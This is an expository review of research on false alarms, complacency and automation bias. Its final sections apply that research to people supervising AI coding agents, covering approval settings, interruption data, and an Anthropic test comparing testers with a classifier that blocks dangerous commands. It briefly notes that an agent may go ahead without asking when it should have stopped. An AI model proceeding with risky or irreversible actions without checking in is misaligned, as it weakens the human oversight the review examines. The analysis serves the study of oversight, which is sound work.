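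The format of the numbers makes a large difference to accuracy. In a 1998 study that Schuler describes, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems of this kind. The physicians worked out the correct share in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of people, as in the table above.

### The cry-wolf effect

An operator can learn from experience that most alarms are false without knowing the formula. After many false alarms, people tend to ignore true ones or respond to them late. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a name that comes from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's work in the early 1980s. The false-alarm group in the eye-tracking experiment showed this effect. An AI agent that repeatedly asks permission for harmless actions may create the same problem.

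James Bliss and colleagues found in the 1990s that people often roughly match their response rate to the percentage of alarms that are true, which is called probability matching. If 70% of alarms are true, they respond to about 70%. This is a poor strategy if they cannot tell which alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random 70% will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who responds to every alarm will be right 70% of the time. Other people respond to all of the alarms or to none.

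Whether it is better to respond to every alarm or to none depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The 1-in-100 detector gives about five false alarms for every true one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if ignoring a true alarm does more than about five times as much harm as responding to a false one, as is clearly the case for a fire alarm. With the 1-in-1,000 detector, ignoring a true alarm would have to do more than 53 times as much harm.

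Operators can often check an alarm instead of simply acting on it or ignoring it. Schuler describes Yang's rule for choosing among the three. In one example, both types of error reduce the payoff equally, and checking reduces it by a quarter as much. The operator should then ignore alarms if fewer than 25% are true, act on them without checking if more than 75% are true, and check them in between.

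Schuler also combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every increase of ten percentage points in the share of alarms that were true, people acted on alarms without checking about seven points more often and checked them about five points less often, though only three studies had measured checking. This looks like a milder form of probability matching, but these are group averages, and the same averages could come from a group in which some people respond to every alarm and others to none.

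The cry-wolf effect also depends on whether people can check alarms. Manzey and colleagues (2014, summarised by Schuler) tested this in four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check alarms, many ignored those that were usually false. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but began to ignore alarms again when their other task became harder. The effect may therefore come as much from a lack of time or information as from a loss of trust.

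### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control seems a likely place to find the cry-wolf effect, because its alerts are often false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of collision alerts and 91% of low-altitude alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a genuine alert that controllers had learned to ignore might count as a nuisance.

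Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used aircraft tracks to judge separately whether each alert was true and how controllers responded. They analysed 495 collision alerts, of which 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across the control centres. If false alerts caused a cry-wolf effect, controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts should have ignored more true alerts or responded to them later.

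Wickens and colleagues found no sign of either. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. Controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that centres with more false alerts also did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

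Unlike the drone operators, these controllers had watching aircraft as their main job, so they often already knew about a conflict and could see whether an alert was false. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check whether the alarms are true. When a conflict was hard to visualise, the controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less.

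The study compared only five centres, so it cannot rule out a weaker effect. The comparison also would not have revealed an effect if false alerts had slowed controllers equally at every centre. More than half of the alerts were true, a much higher share than a detector of rare events usually achieves. The findings give little reason to expect the same result from an operator who is busy with something else and receives 53 false alarms for every true one.

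### Telling people the false-alarm rate

If operators lose trust because false alarms surprise them, it may help to tell them how many to expect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 adults who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. The researchers had digitally added a mine to half of the images. In two blocks of 100 images, a recognition program drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine.

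In both blocks, the program was right on 83% of images and had a d′ of 2.0, but its threshold differed. In one block it gave six false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in the other it gave 12 false alarms and missed five. Before each block, the researchers told half of the participants whether to expect a false-alarm rate of 12% or 24%, and explained that a higher rate might mean fewer missed mines. Nobody received feedback on their answers during these blocks.

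Participants who knew the rate trusted the program more (p = 0.04), whichever threshold it used. Doubling the number of false alarms did not significantly affect trust in either group. This may be partly because most of the program's alarms were true with either threshold (79% with the lower one and 87% with the higher one). Participants also received no feedback, so they may not have been able to tell that the number of false alarms had changed.

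Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the program marked more of them, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Informed participants kept to about the same standard for reporting a mine in both blocks. Knocton and colleagues see this consistency as a benefit, but it did not make answers more accurate. Participants were right on 81% and 82% of images with the program, and on 84% in their second block without it. The program was about as accurate as they were, so they had little to gain from following it.

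The false-alarm rate may also be the wrong number to give people. It is the share of mine-free images that the program marks, but an operator who sees a rectangle needs to know how likely it is to contain a mine. The instructions could have misled participants, because they described the 24% false-alarm rate as a share of all trials, when false alarms occurred on only 12% of them.

Two other experiments that Schuler describes are consistent with this. Bagheri and Jamieson told people an aid's hit rate and its rate of correct rejections, and performance did not improve. Wang and colleagues studied an aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. They told people how often its identifications were correct, and people's reliance became more appropriate. The tasks differed in other ways, so comparing the two kinds of information in the same task would be more convincing. Some alarms provide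 more specific information by giving a separate estimate of certainty for each case.

### When a classifier learns the wrong base rate

A machine-learning classifier will tend to give too many false alarms for a condition that is much more common in its training data than in the population. Researchers call this lopsided mix of training data "class imbalance". For instance, a program trained during a dengue outbreak may keep diagnosing dengue after the outbreak ends.

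Von Felten and colleagues ran an online experiment with 46 people in Britain to study how people respond to such a program. Participants saw lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue. They then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

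Participants used each of two models for 60 patients. The balanced model's training data had equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while dengue made up about 90% of the unbalanced model's. The unbalanced model scored 95% on its training data but 73% on a balanced test, where the balanced model scored 82%. To keep this difference in accuracy from affecting the results, von Felten and colleagues chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model. Participants therefore saw the same number of errors from both models, but in different patterns.

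| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong (relative AI reliance) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 58% | 75% |

People rejected more of the unbalanced model's bad advice, but they also rejected nearly all of its good advice. With this model, 39 of the 46 participants mostly kept their own answers, while seven did so with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the repeated dengue diagnoses and began to ignore the model's advice, much as operators ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

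The unbalanced model still influenced participants. After seeing its advice, they were more likely to choose dengue, while the balanced model's advice made them less likely to. Over successive patients, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the unbalanced model's advice on each one. With the balanced model, these first answers moved away from dengue and influenza and towards colds. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the unbalanced model made base-rate neglect worse and the balanced model reduced it. A user who distrusts an AI's individual diagnoses may therefore still come to believe that the disease it repeatedly predicts is common.

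The researchers' choice of patients makes both findings harder to interpret. The balanced model's patients were spread evenly over the three diseases, and the unbalanced model's included more cases of dengue. A participant who relied on the base rates in the instructions would have rejected most diagnoses of dengue, and the researchers would have counted this as a failure to follow good advice. The low figure of 12% may therefore partly reflect sensible use of those base rates. The extra dengue cases may also explain some of the dengue answers, although they do not readily explain why participants gave that answer more often as the experiment went on.

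## Why people stop watching automation that rarely fails

Some automation fails without any alarm. The green "OK" light stays on, or the autopilot disengages while the crew is busy, and nobody notices the failure unless they happen to be looking. Complacency means watching automation less closely than its failure rate warrants, and missing failures as a result. NASA used the word in the 1970s to classify aircraft incidents, and its coding manual attributed complacency to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Incident reports could not show whether automation had caused the lapse, so researchers needed an experiment to find out.

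### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues used the four-gauge task to look for complacency. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that people form when they first encounter it and that each similar encounter reinforces. An operator whose monitor always performs the same way should therefore settle on a view of it early and stop checking, while an operator whose monitor's performance keeps changing should stay alert.

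In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues reported two experiments in which 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions. In one experiment, participants had to operate a joystick and manage fuel while also overseeing an automated monitor whose reliability was either constant or alternating. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant monitor were much worse at catching its failures than those with the alternating one.

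In the 1992 report, the groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people with the changing monitor were catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, operators of constant automation caught between a fifth and a half of its failures, depending on their attitude to automation.

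The number of failures cannot explain the gap, because the changing monitor missed an average of 4.5 faults every ten minutes, the same as the average for the two constant monitors (two and seven). The more watchful group did not neglect its other work either, since both groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automated monitor, so operators had to catch every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did worse than the other group. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that complacency could limit how well person and machine cope with a total breakdown, even if the automation had been 99% reliable until then.

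In the other 1993 experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people caught the monitor's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed. They could evidently see a shifted pointer and knew how to respond, so the poor detection depended on having other tasks to do. The position of the gauges did not explain it, because when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved them to the centre of the screen in 1997, operators using a monitor with constant reliability still missed many failures.

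In the constant group of Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, operators whose monitor caught 56.25% of faults were no more watchful than operators whose monitor caught 87.5%. This does not fit the idea that people relax because automation is good. However, with only about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Bagheri and Jamieson found a difference when they repeated the experiment in 2004 with 24 people and an eye tracker. Only the group with the constant 87.5% monitor did badly, so constant low reliability may not cause complacency. In both experiments, people were worse at detecting faults the monitor missed when its reliability was constantly high than when it changed.

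### A single failure

Even the better automated monitor missed two faults every ten minutes, a failure rate that would be intolerable in an aircraft. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman reduced this to one failure, either early or late in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people who had other tasks noticed an early failure, and fewer noticed a late one. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), Bailey and Scerbo had people monitor automated systems while flying manually. People were worse at detecting failures when the automation was more reliable, and those who trusted it more monitored it less well.

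*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) tested even more reliable automation. In the experiment, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

The miss was probably easier to overlook because it left the screen looking normal. The same difference appeared with much less reliable automation. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants overlooked misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms, and they overlooked more failures of both kinds when their workload was high.

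In the near-perfect experiment, trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not. An operator who overlooks a failure believes the system has worked perfectly for another half hour. Inattention can therefore increase trust, which gives the operator a reason to watch even less closely. Operators in the gauge experiments also got no feedback on the faults they missed, although the pointer jumped back to the centre and held still for a moment when they caught one. Single failures may do so little to keep people alert partly because most people never notice them and so learn nothing from them.

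### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and explained complacency by how people divide their attention between tasks. Operators have to attend to the manual tasks, because the joystick target drifts as soon as they neglect it. They can usually ignore the automated task without anything bad happening, so they gradually shift their attention to the manual tasks, until they notice an automation failure and the trend reverses. On this account, complacency occurs only when tasks compete for attention, which fits the finding that people detected failures efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch. Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it.

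A computer simulation supports the idea that ordinary learning is enough to produce the effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a model, based on neural network principles, that reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying the automation's reliability, and the recovery that follows when operators temporarily get manual control back. Nothing in the model corresponds to smugness or laziness, but fitting the results does not prove that people work the same way.

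Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. In Bagheri and Jamieson's replication, the group that caught the fewest failures also looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated monitoring task less often when they trusted its performance more. Trust based on how the automation works or what its designers intended it for made no such difference.

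The same shift occurs in professionals. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues tested airline pilots in a full flight simulator. With a high level of automation, the pilots flew better and had a lower workload, but spent less time looking at important flight parameters. This might be dangerous, or a sensible use of the time the automation freed. Gaze data alone are not enough to tell which, because they don't show how much the pilots should have looked.

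### When not looking is the best policy

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this whole line of research, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who divides their attention among several tasks as well as possible will still miss some failures, because they cannot look everywhere at once. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that real operators look less often. Moray later called looking at the ideal rate "eutectic" and looking more often "sceptical".

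Constant vigilance can be far from the best policy, as a simple example shows. Suppose that checking one case takes 1 unit of effort and always reveals a failure in time to prevent harm, and that each missed failure does harm equivalent to 50 units of effort. The expected harm from not checking a case is 50 times the probability of failure, so checking is worthwhile only if that probability is above 1/50, or 2%. The table gives the expected effort and harm for 1,000 cases.

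| Failure rate | Cost of checking every case | Cost of checking none | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,500 | Check every case |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | No difference |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | Check none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | Check none |

When the automation fails in 1% of cases, an operator who never checks will miss all ten failures but will still have chosen the cheaper policy. An experimenter who counted only detections would give this operator the worst possible score. However, which policy is cheaper depends heavily on the cost of a miss. If each missed failure cost 500 instead of 50, never checking would cost 5,000 and the operator ought to check every case.

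The example also assumes that the operator knows the failure rate and that it never changes. An operator who never checks cannot find out that the automation has got worse, so some checking is worthwhile even when each check uses more than it saves on average. Checking a random one in 20 cases would use 50 units per 1,000 cases and save about 25 by catching the occasional failure, a net loss of 25. If the failure rate then rose to 5%, those 50 checks would turn up at least two failures 72% of the time, compared with 9% if the rate had stayed at 1%.

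Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for the gauge experiment. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), a chapter in IFIP's *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, they gave each of the three tasks a penalty that falls as the operator looks at that task more often. To estimate the penalties, they had a few people look at one task at a time, to the beat of a metronome, and measured how well they did. They then calculated how to divide looks among the tasks for the lowest total penalty, assuming one look per second. The ideal operator looks at the joystick display every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals are almost identical for the 87.5% monitor and the 56.25% monitor.

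By this standard, people with the constant 87.5% monitor looked at the gauges too little, and their strategy was less efficient than any other group's. But after the first half hour they began to look more efficiently, and by the eighth ten-minute block their monitoring was comparable to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this is not complacency, because complacency should get worse as people gain experience with reliable automation.

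A weakness of their standard is that missing every failure carries the same penalty whether there are two failures in ten minutes or seven, which helps explain why the ideal rate is the same for both monitors. If each missed failure carries a fixed penalty instead, the best policy differs between the monitors. Looking every 4.3 seconds means about 140 looks in ten minutes. At the prices in the example, those looks cost 140 units and could save at most 100 with the better monitor, but 350 with the worse one. Operators of the better monitor would then have good reason to look less often than the model's ideal rate.

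Whether those operators were complacent depends on what they gave up by checking the monitor, which the experimenters never specified. But people whose monitor varied in reliability caught most of its failures without doing any worse at the other two tasks, so the extra checking seems to have had little downside, apart from effort that nobody measured. This makes it hard to defend the constant-reliability group's poor detection as a sensible compromise.

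Other evidence suggests that people don't match their attention to how often automation fails. Foroughi and colleagues found that people looked about equally often at the three displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The worst display made six times as many errors as the best, so it deserved more attention if all errors mattered equally. The researchers suggest that people start from a single level of trust in the whole system instead of judging each display separately. Such people might watch one display too little while watching another too much, and calling them complacent would describe only the display they neglect.

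Moray and Inagaki also had a practical worry about the word. They write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator" when the system's design may be at fault, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The article also describes an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in accidents and near misses involving track workers, at 75%. Aerossurance points out that investigators may have used the phrase as a convenient label. A railway can learn little from that figure about what to change. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, how well similar people watched depended on how the monitor behaved and what else they had to do.

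### Looking without acting

Supervised driving automation gives drivers a similar job. The car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must watch the traffic and take over if the car fails to respond to a hazard. Carmakers can encourage drivers to keep watching with reminders that sound or flash when they look away from the road or take their hands off the wheel.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The automation followed another car without trouble for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road that the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's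 responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

These drivers would have scored well on eye-tracking measures of monitoring. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had looked at the hazard without understanding that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. They may also have felt safer on a test track than they would have on a public road. But a crash is so much worse than the effort of turning the steering wheel that saving this effort cannot justify waiting for the automation once the hazard is in view.

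This result also weakens Bagheri and Jamieson's case against complacency. The people using the monitor whose reliability stayed at 87.5% eventually looked at the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else, but they still caught fewer failures. They may have looked at the wrong times or, like the drivers, looked at a fault without registering it as one. A sampling model counts every look as a check, but after the automation has worked for a long time, people may look without really checking.

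Reminders to look are therefore only a partial remedy. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the available remedies into six groups, one of which is to avoid giving drivers the supervisor's role.

### Supervising a coding agent

People who use AI agents now choose how closely to watch them. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, requires the user's approval for each action by default. Users can switch to automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. A user who reads each request before approving it is judging individual outputs. With automatic approval, the user has to notice unprompted that something is going wrong, much like the operator with the gauges.

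Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this choice changes with experience, based on usage from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn here starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
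| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

The first row alone looks like complacency, because people give up a check they used to make over months of mostly successful work. The second row is evidence against complacency, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change of method, with users no longer approving every action but watching the work and stepping in when needed. Users would then have found a better sampling policy, in the terms of Moray and Inagaki's objection.

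That reading is plausible. Programmers can easily check most of a coding agent's work afterwards by running the code, so an error they miss at first may do little harm. Approving dozens of harmless steps takes time and catches few errors. Anthropic's own staff also seem to have lost nothing by intervening less. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

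But an increase in interruptions can have other causes. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad action instead of interrupting, but after switching to automatic approval, they can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were stopping fewer bad actions in total. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving every step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start than those who gave up after ten.

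Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The averages also don't show whether people interrupt sessions that run on automatic approval or mainly those where they still approve each step.

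The agent often stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions work somewhat like an alarm, so users don't have to watch all the time. Users can safely rely on them only if the agent seldom goes ahead when it should have asked, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

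To tell complacency from good sampling, researchers would need to know the share of failures that people caught, which is what made the gauge experiments informative. Interruption counts measure how often people stepped in, but not how often they should have. Researchers could plant errors in an agent's work and compare how many of them new and experienced users stop in time. They would also have to vary how serious the errors' consequences are. In Anthropic's wider data on agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. By the arithmetic of the worked example, a user might be right to let nearly all other actions through but wrong to approve the irreversible ones automatically.

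## Why people accept wrong advice and approve bad work

Many people who work with automation have to accept or reject a particular diagnosis, warning or piece of code. They accept many bad ones, even though their job looks easier than that of an operator who watches gauges and has to notice a failure unprompted. Researchers call this automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

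Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to respond to a problem because the aid did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

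Of the 100 events in the flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly. Skitka does not report the figure marked "about 6", but it follows from the other figures.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
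| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. On average, students who had it responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events than students without it, and to about six fewer of the other 12. A student who only followed the aid's recommendations would have handled 88 events correctly, almost exactly the aided group's average. A student who used its correct announcements but stayed as alert as the unaided group on the other 12 events would have handled about 95 correctly.

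The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but students estimated 82% on average. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, so overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

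These trials had no comparison group without the warning system. In a separate study cited by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

Faulty memory may help explain why the pilots' answers differed from their actions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that the pilots were likely to "remember" seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will not feel that they acted on the warning alone. Asking people whether they checked is therefore a poor way to find out whether they did.

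Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may be because feeling accountable makes people check, or because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

### Proposed causes

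Skitka told Aviation Today that much of the problem comes from people taking short cuts, because accepting an answer is easier than working one out. She and her colleagues also proposed that people defer to a computer as they would to an authority, and that they leave part of the responsibility to it as they would to a teammate. The teammate explanation fits a long-established finding in psychology that people often try less hard in a group than alone.

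As with monitoring, saving effort can be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm. It may have been partly reasonable for the students, who also had a joystick task to attend to and little to lose from mistakes. It is harder to justify for the pilots, who could have checked the other fire indicators in much less time than it takes to deal with a lost engine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which also suggests that effort matters.

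The evidence for shared responsibility is weaker. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66), as did those who believed it made them more accurate (r = 0.59). But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), but her discussion reports the opposite.

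In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two, in which both members were responsible for watching the instruments. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the crews did no better than the individuals. Crew members may have left the checking to each other, or the co-pilots may have been too busy to help, since they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

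The same experiment tested three kinds of training. Students who were told that they *must* verify each instruction followed about as many wrong ones as students who were told only that they could. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen did not help either. Explaining the two kinds of error and people's tendency to make them reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

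People may also discount evidence that contradicts the machine. This is hard to establish from their actions alone, because someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, may have looked without taking in the readings, or may have understood the readings and decided to trust the machine instead. Only the last of these is discounting the evidence, and better displays or more time to look would do little to prevent it.

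### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss a problem when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested people on a search task that resembled baggage screening. People missed a much larger share of the targets when few of the images contained one.

The usual explanation is that people change their threshold for reporting a target. According to *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, people probably try to keep the numbers of misses and false alarms about equal. This leads to a neutral threshold if half the images contain a target. If few do, people have many more chances to give a false alarm than to miss a target, so they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and miss a larger share of the targets.

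The same reasoning applies to a person who reviews a machine's output, with the machine's errors as the targets. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.0 for telling wrong outputs from right ones, and sets the threshold to produce equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The table shows what happens as the system improves.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share of them that the reviewer misses | Wrong outputs that get through |
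|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 100 | 39% | 39 |
| 2% | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| 1% | 10 | 68% | 7 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row but catches a smaller share of the errors when the system makes fewer of them. The better system is still safer, because fewer errors get through in total. But cutting the system's error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, reduces the errors that get through less than sixfold.

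Raising the threshold is not a mistake in itself. A reviewer who wanted only to make as few wrong decisions as possible would demand even stronger evidence, and would miss 90% of the errors in the last row. But a missed bomb or tumour does far more harm than a false alarm, so a reviewer who counts the two as equal will set the threshold much too high.

In the mobile game *Airport Scanner*, players search luggage for illegal items, some of which are much rarer than the targets a laboratory can easily use. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see or less familiar, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

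Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label AI training data missed more targets as targets became rarer. Combining several people's answers usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one condition, where 10% of the cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more answers did not reduce the misses, since a majority vote cannot correct an error that most voters make.

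The prediction for people who review AI is less certain than the table suggests, because the prevalence effect may depend on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who were told after each display whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Among another 98 people who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, and false alarms increased. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and lower their threshold for reporting one.

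Many reviewers of AI output rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong, so they may be more like the group without feedback. But a target that appears in one display out of five is not very rare, and much rarer targets might give a different result. Some misses may also be unrelated to a threshold. Searchers who can take back their last answer often catch their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but responded too quickly.

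### One dangerous command

Coding agents are a natural test of how people handle rare errors, because nearly all the commands the agents propose are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped making approval of each action the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

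To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

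Testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking the testers as well as the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Some commands were evidently harder for both to recognise, so the testers added less than expected from their overall catch rate.

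Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop would be expected if approval becomes a habit, or if people raise their threshold for blocking after a run of harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

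Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing the prompts, and the design may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to protect. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People might read prompts more carefully when the command would delete their own work, but the experiment does not show how much more carefully.

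Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier and the testers each blocked in this test. Without those false-alarm figures, readers cannot calculate how much better the classifier was at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, though a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain only by a difference in how readily each blocked commands.

Data from ordinary use suggest that people review some things more carefully. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That rate alone is weak evidence, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were safe. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be safe but not what they wanted.

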